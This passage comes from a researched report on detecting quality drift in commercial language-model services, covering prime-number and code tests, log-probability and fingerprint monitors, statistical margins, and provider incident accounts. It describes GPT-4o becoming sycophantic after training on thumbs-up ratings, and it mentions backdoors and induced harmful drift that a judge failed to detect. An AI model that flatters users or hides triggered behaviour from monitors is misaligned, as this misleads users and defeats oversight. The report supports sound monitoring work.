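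Any test of this kind detects only what its prompts provoke and its scorer can recognise. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, faults that appear only after a particular trigger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a change that a judge missed. The researchers exposed models to different proportions of harmful examples, then had a judge rate their replies from 1 to 7. The judge agreed closely with a second judge from another model family and detected the same differences between harmful and correct examples as a separate classifier did. But when 75% of the examples were harmful and the model's reasoning was switched on, the judge's ratings showed essentially none of the known drift.

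## Long-run tracking of live model services

Customers of a rented model don't know when or how it changed, unlike researchers in injected-change experiments. But they can send the same requests to the live service on a schedule, store the results, and look for a point where the pattern changes.

Long-run tracking catches changes that providers actually make. Fixed requests rule out input drift as a cause of alarms, and comparing the outputs with a program rules out judge drift. But there is no reference list of changes to check the alarms against, so an outsider usually can't find out whether the provider changed anything, and nobody can count the changes the monitor missed.

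### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task. OpenAI offered the versions separately, so the study did not look for hidden changes, but it drew wide attention to how much a service can change in three months.

The best-known result is from a test of identifying prime numbers. In the latest version of the paper, the test has 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

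Most of GPT-4's drop in score came from a change in how it answered. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, but the June version's averaged four, enough for a yes or a no. Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

The first version of the paper used only primes, and many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 was losing its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. On a test of only primes, that change looks like a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of lost capability. They argued that a model's capabilities come from its long and expensive initial training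 and should stay largely the same, while the cheaper fine-tuning that developers repeat regularly changes how the model responds to a particular prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task, which is hard to reconcile with the March version's later score of 84% on a balanced test. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. They left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and about 95% of composites in that range have such a factor. The March version could identify 16,450 as even, so it seems to have handled the easy cases and guessed on the hard ones.

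The code results show even more clearly that a score can fall when ability doesn't. Chen and colleagues sent each version's answers to 50 easy programming problems directly to an automatic checker. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which the checker couldn't run. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. (The first version of the paper didn't check whether the code was correct, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out.) With only 50 problems, the rise is a little under two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had got better at coding, but it does rule out a decline as large as the one in the raw figures.

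A customer's product would still have broken if it ran the code directly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability. The June version had also become worse at following the prompt's instruction to return only code.

Chen and colleagues also checked how often GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed when the same version was run twice. Answers to 2.8% of the questions differed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, which is far too large a gap for chance. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so some of the changes corrected mistakes. Without a rerun of each version on the same exam, it's unclear how many of those answers would have changed between runs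 of the same version.

Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

Testing on only two dates also can't show when a change happened or whether it lasted. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every month and found that its scores changed in steps, first between March and April and again between June and July. Its score on a reading test fell from 58.1% to 48.2% in the first step. On a test of recognising emotions, its score rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July but was back at 25.1% by September, so comparing only June and September would have shown almost no change.

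More recent work has the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An update is a likely cause, but two measurements can't show when in those two months the change happened.

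### Tracking the probability of one word

Frequent testing with ordinary benchmarks is expensive. The DailyBench project ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a service every hour for about 14 cents a year.

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some services return the logarithms of the highest few. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log probabilities. Almost any change to the weights should move them slightly, even if the token itself stays the same. They also vary a little between identical requests, because of the batching and rounding effects described earlier, so the method compares averages from two periods:

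S = average, over all the tokens returned, of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period, and −0.7, −1.4 and −3.3 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so their average, S, is 0.2. To test whether chance could produce an S this large, the researchers pool the responses from both periods, split them at random many times, and recalculate S for each split. If hardly any random split gives an S of at least 0.2, the service has probably changed.

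The researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one (0.5 is guessing). Log probabilities scored 0.915, and a test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so the overall gain is modest. But running the algebra test hourly would cost $332 a year, and log probabilities were much better at detecting small changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

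Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 live endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. The endpoints came from ten providers. They compared each day's 24 responses with the next day's 24 and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token on the list has changed by a factor of about 2.7, which is a large shift. The live rule is therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory test and probably missed many small changes.

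Even so, it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability because the weights are public. The other three were at xAI and Azure, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Part of the imbalance arises because the researchers tracked open-weight models more. If xAI, Azure and OpenAI served the closed models, as the counts suggest, open-weight models made up about three-quarters of the tracking time. Their rate of suspected changes was still about four times as high, at 1.1 per endpoint per year compared with 0.27.

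No provider confirmed any of the 37 alarms. The researchers asked about some of the earlier ones in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The high threshold makes it unlikely that most of the alarms were due to chance, but it doesn't show what caused them. In one case, at the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers suspect a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens.

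The method also depends on what the provider allows. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many providers, returned log probabilities. One afternoon in September 2025, requests for fewer than 16 tokens began to fail for the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own service still accepted them.

### Near-ties

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without using log probabilities. They look for prompts, which they call border inputs, where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

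A tie makes the output very sensitive at low temperatures. For two tokens, the chance that the model picks the first is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

The gap is the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. Suppose the gap is 0 and a small change to the weights increases it to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the chance of the first token rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a few requests are enough, because a model that used to return each token half the time now almost always returns the first. If the gap instead falls from 2 to 1.99, the model picks the first token practically every time at this temperature, both before and after, so the change can't be detected. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit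 for tied prompts and shrinks to zero for the rest.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but the limited precision of computer arithmetic makes them fairly common. The researchers find them by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get different answers. Of 131 endpoints, between 73% and 78% had at least one such prompt, depending on how many prompts the researchers tried and how they handled models that reason before answering.

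Each check then sends five border inputs three times each and compares the results with 50 stored answers per input. Three requests per input is a small sample, since an input evenly split between two answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. All five inputs will do so in only about one check in 1,000, if the answers are independent.

In laboratory tests on nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest alternative that also used only output text, a statistical comparison of longer replies, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Where log probabilities were available, they did slightly better than border inputs.

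Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting only those where the answers had been stable for at least four days before and stayed different for at least four days afterwards. One matched a public announcement on 29 January 2026 by the provider Together AI that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other providers, around the time that Together AI also replaced that model, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

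Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from the log-probability study. This doesn't show that providers have become less stable, because the newer study chose cheap endpoints and used a more sensitive rule. Its only confirmed detection was the replacement of an entire model, so the evidence that border inputs can detect small changes still comes from the laboratory.

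### Fingerprints of whole replies

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests, spread over a fixed set of prompts, and converts each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The result is a fingerprint of the endpoint at that time. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds them up:

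energy distance = 2 × average distance between old and new replies − average distance among old replies − average distance among new replies

If the endpoint hasn't changed, replies are as far apart between the old and new sets as within each set, so the terms cancel on average. Subtracting the last two terms prevents varied replies alone from making an endpoint look changed. Randomly re-splitting the replies gives the significance of each comparison, and e-values, the statistics behind the betting method, accumulate the evidence over time. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

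The researchers tested five kinds of change on models they ran themselves. The system detected four of them at the next fingerprint: a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, different serving software, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The paper doesn't report how often the system raises false alarms over long periods without a change.

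In November 2025, results on live endpoints for Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct differed widely between providers. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised no alarms, while nearly every new fingerprint from DeepInfra raised one. A provider is unlikely to replace a model every few hours, so DeepInfra was more likely spreading requests over machines that behaved differently. That would be instability rather than drift, and a monitor that resets its baseline after each alarm cannot easily distinguish the two.

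In December 2025, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

| | Log probabilities | Border inputs | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider needs | Log probabilities, on 23% of endpoints tested | Output text and a near-tie, found on 73–78% | Output text |
| Requests per check | 1, compared in groups of 24 | 15 | 800 |
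| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 | Not reported |
| Laboratory result | AUC 0.915 on five models | AUC 0.90 on nine models | Found all five kinds of change, one slowly |
| Live changes that a provider confirmed | None of 37 | 1 of 8, from a changelog | 1 |

A customer with access to log probabilities should probably start with those. Border inputs suit most other endpoints, but the customer may have to find new ones after every change, because the old ties will have broken. The fingerprints need far more requests, but they use the same prompts on every endpoint and cover more than the first token of a reply. A setting that only cuts long answers short, for example, may not change the first token.

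All three methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect a provider that served the wrong model from the start. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare the service with a trusted copy of the model, run by the auditor. For each prompt, they collect one reply from the service and several from the copy, use the copy to score how predictable each reply's words are, and record where the service's reply ranks. If the models are identical, the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top.

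Their rank test uses ordinary prompts, which are also harder for a dishonest provider to recognise and send to the right model than an endless series of requests that contain only the letter "x". The test had more power than two alternatives when the provider replaced the model for only part of the traffic. But it works only for open-weight models that the auditor can run.

### A change in outputs may not be a decline

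These tests show that outputs have changed, but they don't measure quality, so they can't show whether scores have fallen. Parasail's new hardware may have been just as good as the old. Together AI replaced a model with a newer one twice the size, which customers might have welcomed, or which might have broken prompts they had tuned to the old model. The more sensitive a test is, the more of its alarms will come from changes that no customer would notice.

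The shop could still use such a test. If its average score drops on the same day that the log probabilities of its assistant's model depart from their usual pattern, the shop has a reason, independent of the judge, to suspect the provider. It can also run the test on the judge's endpoint. If only the judge's log probabilities have moved, the shop should rescore its anchor set before changing the assistant. Neither test will detect changes to the shop's own prompt, tools or documents if it sends only an "x" to the provider.

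To find out whether the assistant has got worse, the shop still has to score replies from before and after the break. The shop can't query the old version once the provider has removed it, so it needs to have stored the earlier replies in advance.

### Fifty coding tasks a day

MarginLab, a company that says it has no ties to the large AI developers, tracks Claude Code's quality directly by having it attempt 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro every day and counting how many it solves. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this benchmark as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

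Anthropic's 2025 report on degraded models prompted MarginLab's tracker, according to MarginLab's page as quoted in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so the tracker tests the model, the servers and the client software on the customer's computer together, and a fall in the pass rate could come from any of them. This is reasonable for a tracker meant to reflect users' experience, because the faults behind the complaints of spring 2026 were in the client software, not the models (Willison, 2026).

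In January 2026, when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, the tracker flagged a fall from 58% to 54%. *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a post by qwesr123 on the forum Hacker News, called this a statistically significant drop over the past month.

If every run is independent and has a 58% chance of success, the 95% margin of error for one day is:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 50) = 0.137, or about 14 percentage points

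A day's result could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 72% even when nothing is wrong. For a month of 1,500 runs, the margin is 2.5 points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* later reported similar thresholds from the tracker, 13.8 points for 50 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400.

The 58% is itself an estimate, so the 4-point fall has to be compared with the margin for the difference between the two months, which is larger than 2.5 points. If the 58% also came from 1,500 runs, that margin is about 3.5 points, and the fall only just exceeds it. Updating the comparison every day further raises the risk of a false alarm.

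If MarginLab reuses the same 50 tasks, as it appears to, differences in task difficulty cancel out and only run-to-run variation remains. In the repeat-run experiments, this variation accounted for about 22% of the variance in pass rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long professional jobs and about 64% for GLM-5.1 on coding jobs. If Claude Code falls in that range, the margin for the difference between two months shrinks from 3.5 points to between 1.7 and 2.8. That would make the fall stronger evidence that something changed on these tasks.

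The 4-point fall is weaker evidence about coding in general. On 50 tasks, it could come from just two that used to pass every time and now always fail. If that is what happened, the estimated fall for similar tasks that MarginLab didn't test would be 4 points with a margin of error of more than 5, a range that includes no fall at all. If nearly every task had become slightly less reliable, the case for a general decline would be much stronger. The overall pass rate could be the same in both cases, but a table of results for each task could show which one happened.

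Runs on the same day also share a client version and perhaps a server load, and these conditions may last for several days. If they typically moved the pass rate up or down by 3 points from one week to the next, the margin of error for a month's average would grow from 2.5 points to nearly 4, even if nothing had gotten worse.

In the discussion that followed the post, a co-author of the original SWE-bench argued that 50 tasks once a day were too few. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. Five runs of 300 tasks would reduce the daily margin to about 2.5 points on the simple formula, but would take 30 times as much work. MarginLab's developer said the existing test cost $100 to $150 a day at standard prices (a subscription made it much cheaper), so the larger one could cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. The developer agreed that the daily intervals were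 too wide to be very useful and pointed readers to the weekly figures.

A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team also replied, saying that the company had introduced a fault in the client software on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as it found the fault. This confirmed that users had a real problem that week, and some readers may have thought the fault explained the tracker's result.

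The fault was too short to account for the month's 4-point decline by itself. It affected at most three days out of thirty, so it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 40 points, from 58% to 18%. Claude Code would have solved about nine tasks a day instead of 29, a drop that would stand out even with a daily margin of 14 points. A fault that lowered the pass rate by 10 points on each of the three days would explain only 1 point of the decline. The rest could come from chance, from other client releases that month, or from a change in the model or its servers, and the tracker's pass rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

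## Operators' accounts of degradations found late or missed

Outside trackers can show that a service changed, but they usually can't find out why. The company running the service can, and a few companies have published accounts of their faults. These accounts give the cause of each fault and its start and end dates, so readers can work out how long it lasted and which measurements failed to show it.

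The accounts lack a comparison group, such as months in which complaints rose just as much and engineers found nothing wrong, so nobody can calculate from them how often a given warning sign precedes a real fault. Companies also choose which faults to publish, and faults that nobody noticed can't appear in the accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't report score variance or judge agreement in their accounts, so we can only infer from the description of each fault whether either signal would have helped.

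### A fault in 0.8% of requests

Anthropic's 2025 account covers three overlapping serving faults. The first, a routing error that sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, began on 5 August. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers made several models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or write obvious syntax errors in code. A compiler fault appeared at about the same time. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the routing error much more common, and its worst hour came on 31 August.

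Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after the error began. The company admits that it relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to read.

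Even a perfect judge would have had trouble with a fault this rare. Suppose 80% of a system's replies normally pass, and a fault makes every reply it affects fail. If it affects a share f of replies, the pass rate falls by 0.8f. For a single test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fault, the operator needs:

replies needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8f)²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 limits missed faults to 20%. When f is 0.008, the pass rate falls from 80% to 79.36%, and the test needs about 24,000 scored replies. At 50 a day, the shop would need sixteen months to collect them. When f is 0.16, about 60 replies are enough, or 68 if the calculation allows for the higher variance after the pass rate falls.

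The table also shows a milder fault, which spoils only a quarter of the affected replies that would otherwise have passed.

| Share of replies affected | Replies needed if the fault spoils all of them | Replies needed if it spoils a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 24,000 | 390,000 |
| 4% | 970 | 15,500 |
| 16% | 60 | 970 |

A fault that is twenty times rarer takes 400 times as many replies to detect. These figures assume independent replies, an exactly known baseline and a single test, so continuous monitoring would need more replies.

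Score variance might have helped, but only with graded scores. Suppose the shop's scores have their usual standard deviation of 0.15, and the fault lowers 0.8% of them by 0.50. Under the same test, detecting the rise in variance would take about 1,600 replies, compared with 8,700 for the fall in the mean. It would take more than 1,600 if the scores were skewed. Judge agreement would probably have stayed the same.

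Splitting the scores by server would have helped more. If every misrouted reply fails, the operator could expect five such failures in about 625 replies. At an 80% pass rate, five replies in a row would fail by chance only about once in 3,000 times. But the operator has to record which server handled each request and think to check short requests on long-request servers.

About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message. The bad replies clustered within conversations, because once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. An operator would therefore probably have found the fault sooner by scoring whole conversations and looking at the variance between them than by looking at the variance between single replies.

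Different tests suit the other two faults. A simple program can look for Thai characters in an English reply, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process. Repeated runs of the same prompts might have exposed the compiler fault, but only on production servers under normal load, because the fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Even a company with full access to its own system can't always tell which models a fault affected.

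### Three product changes on different schedules

Anthropic published its second account on 23 April 2026. This time, the problems came from three changes to Claude Code and related products. The API, through which other companies' software calls the models, was working normally.

| Change | Dates | Days | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Those that kept the default |
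| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Those idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Those that received the new prompt |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first did not reproduce the problems in its staff's own use or in its evaluations.

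Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the assistant slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic had measured the loss but misjudged how much users would mind, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal tests failed to catch any of the three problems. A small decline across most tasks would probably have changed score variance and judge agreement very little.

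A bug made Anthropic's assistant forgetful and repetitive. The software was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

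Variance is best at detecting severe faults that affect a minority of sessions, so a chart of graded scores for whole sessions might have revealed this one. A judge that read one reply at a time could have missed it, because a repetitive answer can look reasonable on its own. The bug also prevented the servers from reusing stored text from earlier in the session, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of how often this reuse failed, split by how long sessions had been idle, might have exposed the fault directly, without a judge.

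InfoQ also describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Operators can measure this kind of change from the order of tool calls.

Anthropic found the effect of the length limits by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of tests, one of which showed the 3% drop. It doesn't report a margin of error or the number of tests. If it ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false drop, there was a 64% chance that at least one would show a drop even if the length limits did no harm. But scores on the same test fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the two models' results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 tests would show a false drop for both models would be only about 5%.

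It also takes many runs to confirm an effect this small. If the drop was 3 percentage points from a pass rate of 80%, Anthropic would have needed about 2,200 independent runs with the line and 2,200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running the same tasks with and without the line would reduce that number. Variance and judge agreement would have been even less likely to show the effect.

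### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI's test results before it launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025 were mostly favourable, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and now calls that the wrong decision. Noise in the results wasn't the main problem in this case.

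The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, even a change in tone would quickly have produced a lot of feedback, while a small operator might wait months for the same evidence.

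The A/B test may have been poor at finding this fault because OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of user rating that it used to train the update. Training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable replies. If users rate flattering replies highly, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in the test.

Score variance would probably not have helped either. If most replies become a little more flattering and the scoring criteria cover only correctness and helpfulness, the scores may barely change. Two judges that use the same criteria could also keep agreeing. To detect the change, OpenAI needed a criterion for flattery and a comparison of the old and new models' replies to the same prompts. After the rollback, it said it was adding tests for flattery to its deployment process.

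The important disagreement was between the testers and the measurements. OpenAI has promised to give testers' impressions more weight, which seems sensible, but its account doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. The testers' unease before this update was strong evidence if they rarely object, but weak evidence if they feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine.

### Complaints without one large fault

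The nearest thing to a comparison case is Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained that it had got worse, although the team's own use and main product metrics showed no immediate evidence of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated group investigated for a week and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

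OpenAI did find several small problems. Its team tested each type of hardware separately and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. A statistical model relating users' hourly retention to their hardware, software version and other details gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Splitting results by hardware is the same idea as splitting them by server in the routing case.

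Complaints may also have increased because people were using Codex in ways that it handled less well. Users were connecting more tools, and a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly reached its length limit and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance got worse with each compaction in a session.

Another bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Under the earlier assumptions, an operator would need about 250,000 scored sessions to detect a fault of that size from the pass rate. A program that looked for unexpected changes of language would have a 95% chance of encountering at least one case in about 1,200 sessions. The program would need to ignore legitimate translations and quotations, but when a rare fault has an obvious symptom, counting the symptom takes far fewer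 sessions than averaging scores.

The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a security feature that, starting with a release on 1 October 2025, removed certain settings from the programs Codex runs. Without those settings, some programs couldn't find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones instead, with no error message. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release.

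The fault doesn't contradict Tibo's conclusion about the model, because it slowed down tools for a subset of users and left the model unchanged. But it does show that investigators can work full-time for a week and still overlook a real cause of complaints. Judges that read only the final answers would probably have missed it too, since they wouldn't see that a correct answer had arrived late. Timing a fixed set of tool calls could have caught it if the test machines used the affected settings.

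### Relabelling 300 explanations a week

Of the operators covered here, only Netflix tracked agreement and reported the results. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, published in August 2026, describes the weekly human checks at Netflix's recommendation service. Before viewers see an explanation of why they might like a title, a judge passes or rejects the explanation.

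The weekly sample of about 300 explanations contains fixed shares that passed at once, passed after revision, or never passed, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people label each explanation, and the team compares the judge and each rater with the majority label. The team measures the share of good explanations passed, the share of bad ones rejected, and how often the judge rejected a bad one for the right reason. An alert follows if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure.

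The limit therefore changes with the difficulty of the sample. If the raters average 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.03 one week, and 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.06 the next, the limit drops from 0.86 to 0.73. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but a judge that fell from 0.90 to 0.75 would not trigger an alert. A standard deviation calculated from only three or so raters is also imprecise, so the limit will move somewhat by chance.

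During a five-week experiment with tens of millions of viewers, the judge stayed within the limit every week, on every measure. Yet the people who reviewed the explanations repeatedly found faults that didn't show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were worded. Others compared stand-up specials that shared superficial labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Still others met every required criterion but were confusing or oddly framed.

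A second judge would probably not have exposed the third group, because any judge that applied the criteria correctly would pass those explanations. Variance wouldn't have helped either, since the scores were pass or fail. The raters found the faults because they could notice problems the criteria didn't mention. When a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines, which both the raters and the judge then use.

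The team also suggests that a sustained drop in the share of first drafts that pass points to a worse writing model, not judge drift. But a harsher judge would also lower that share, and the weekly human labels could distinguish the two causes. The evidence for the whole process is still limited because the experiments lasted only months, no alert triggered the retuning process in live use, and the team doesn't report how common the extra faults were.

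### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues consulted practitioners through three NIST workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium, respectively. These figures add up to 216, but the publication elsewhere gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. Invitations and self-selection affected who took part, so the results identify participants' concerns but can't show how common any problem is.

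Detecting drift is one of the barriers on that map. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, how to establish a baseline, and how far performance has to move from it before someone should act. They also called measuring uncertainty "underappreciated". The publication lists these as unsolved problems and doesn't recommend a particular statistical test or alarm level.

Operators' accounts may be incomplete or unrepresentative. Participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage. One warned that customers ignore automatic feedback surveys unless they are unhappy. Anthropic and OpenAI both relied partly on user complaints to find faults in their systems, and the users who complained may not have been typical.

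One participant asked how monitoring for drift changes when a team responds quickly to what it finds. The shop could face this problem every week if it edits the assistant's prompt whenever the daily score dips. Many of the dips will be due to chance, and the scores will usually recover the next day whether or not the edit helped. The shop may then keep useless edits, and after enough of them its baseline will no longer describe the current assistant.
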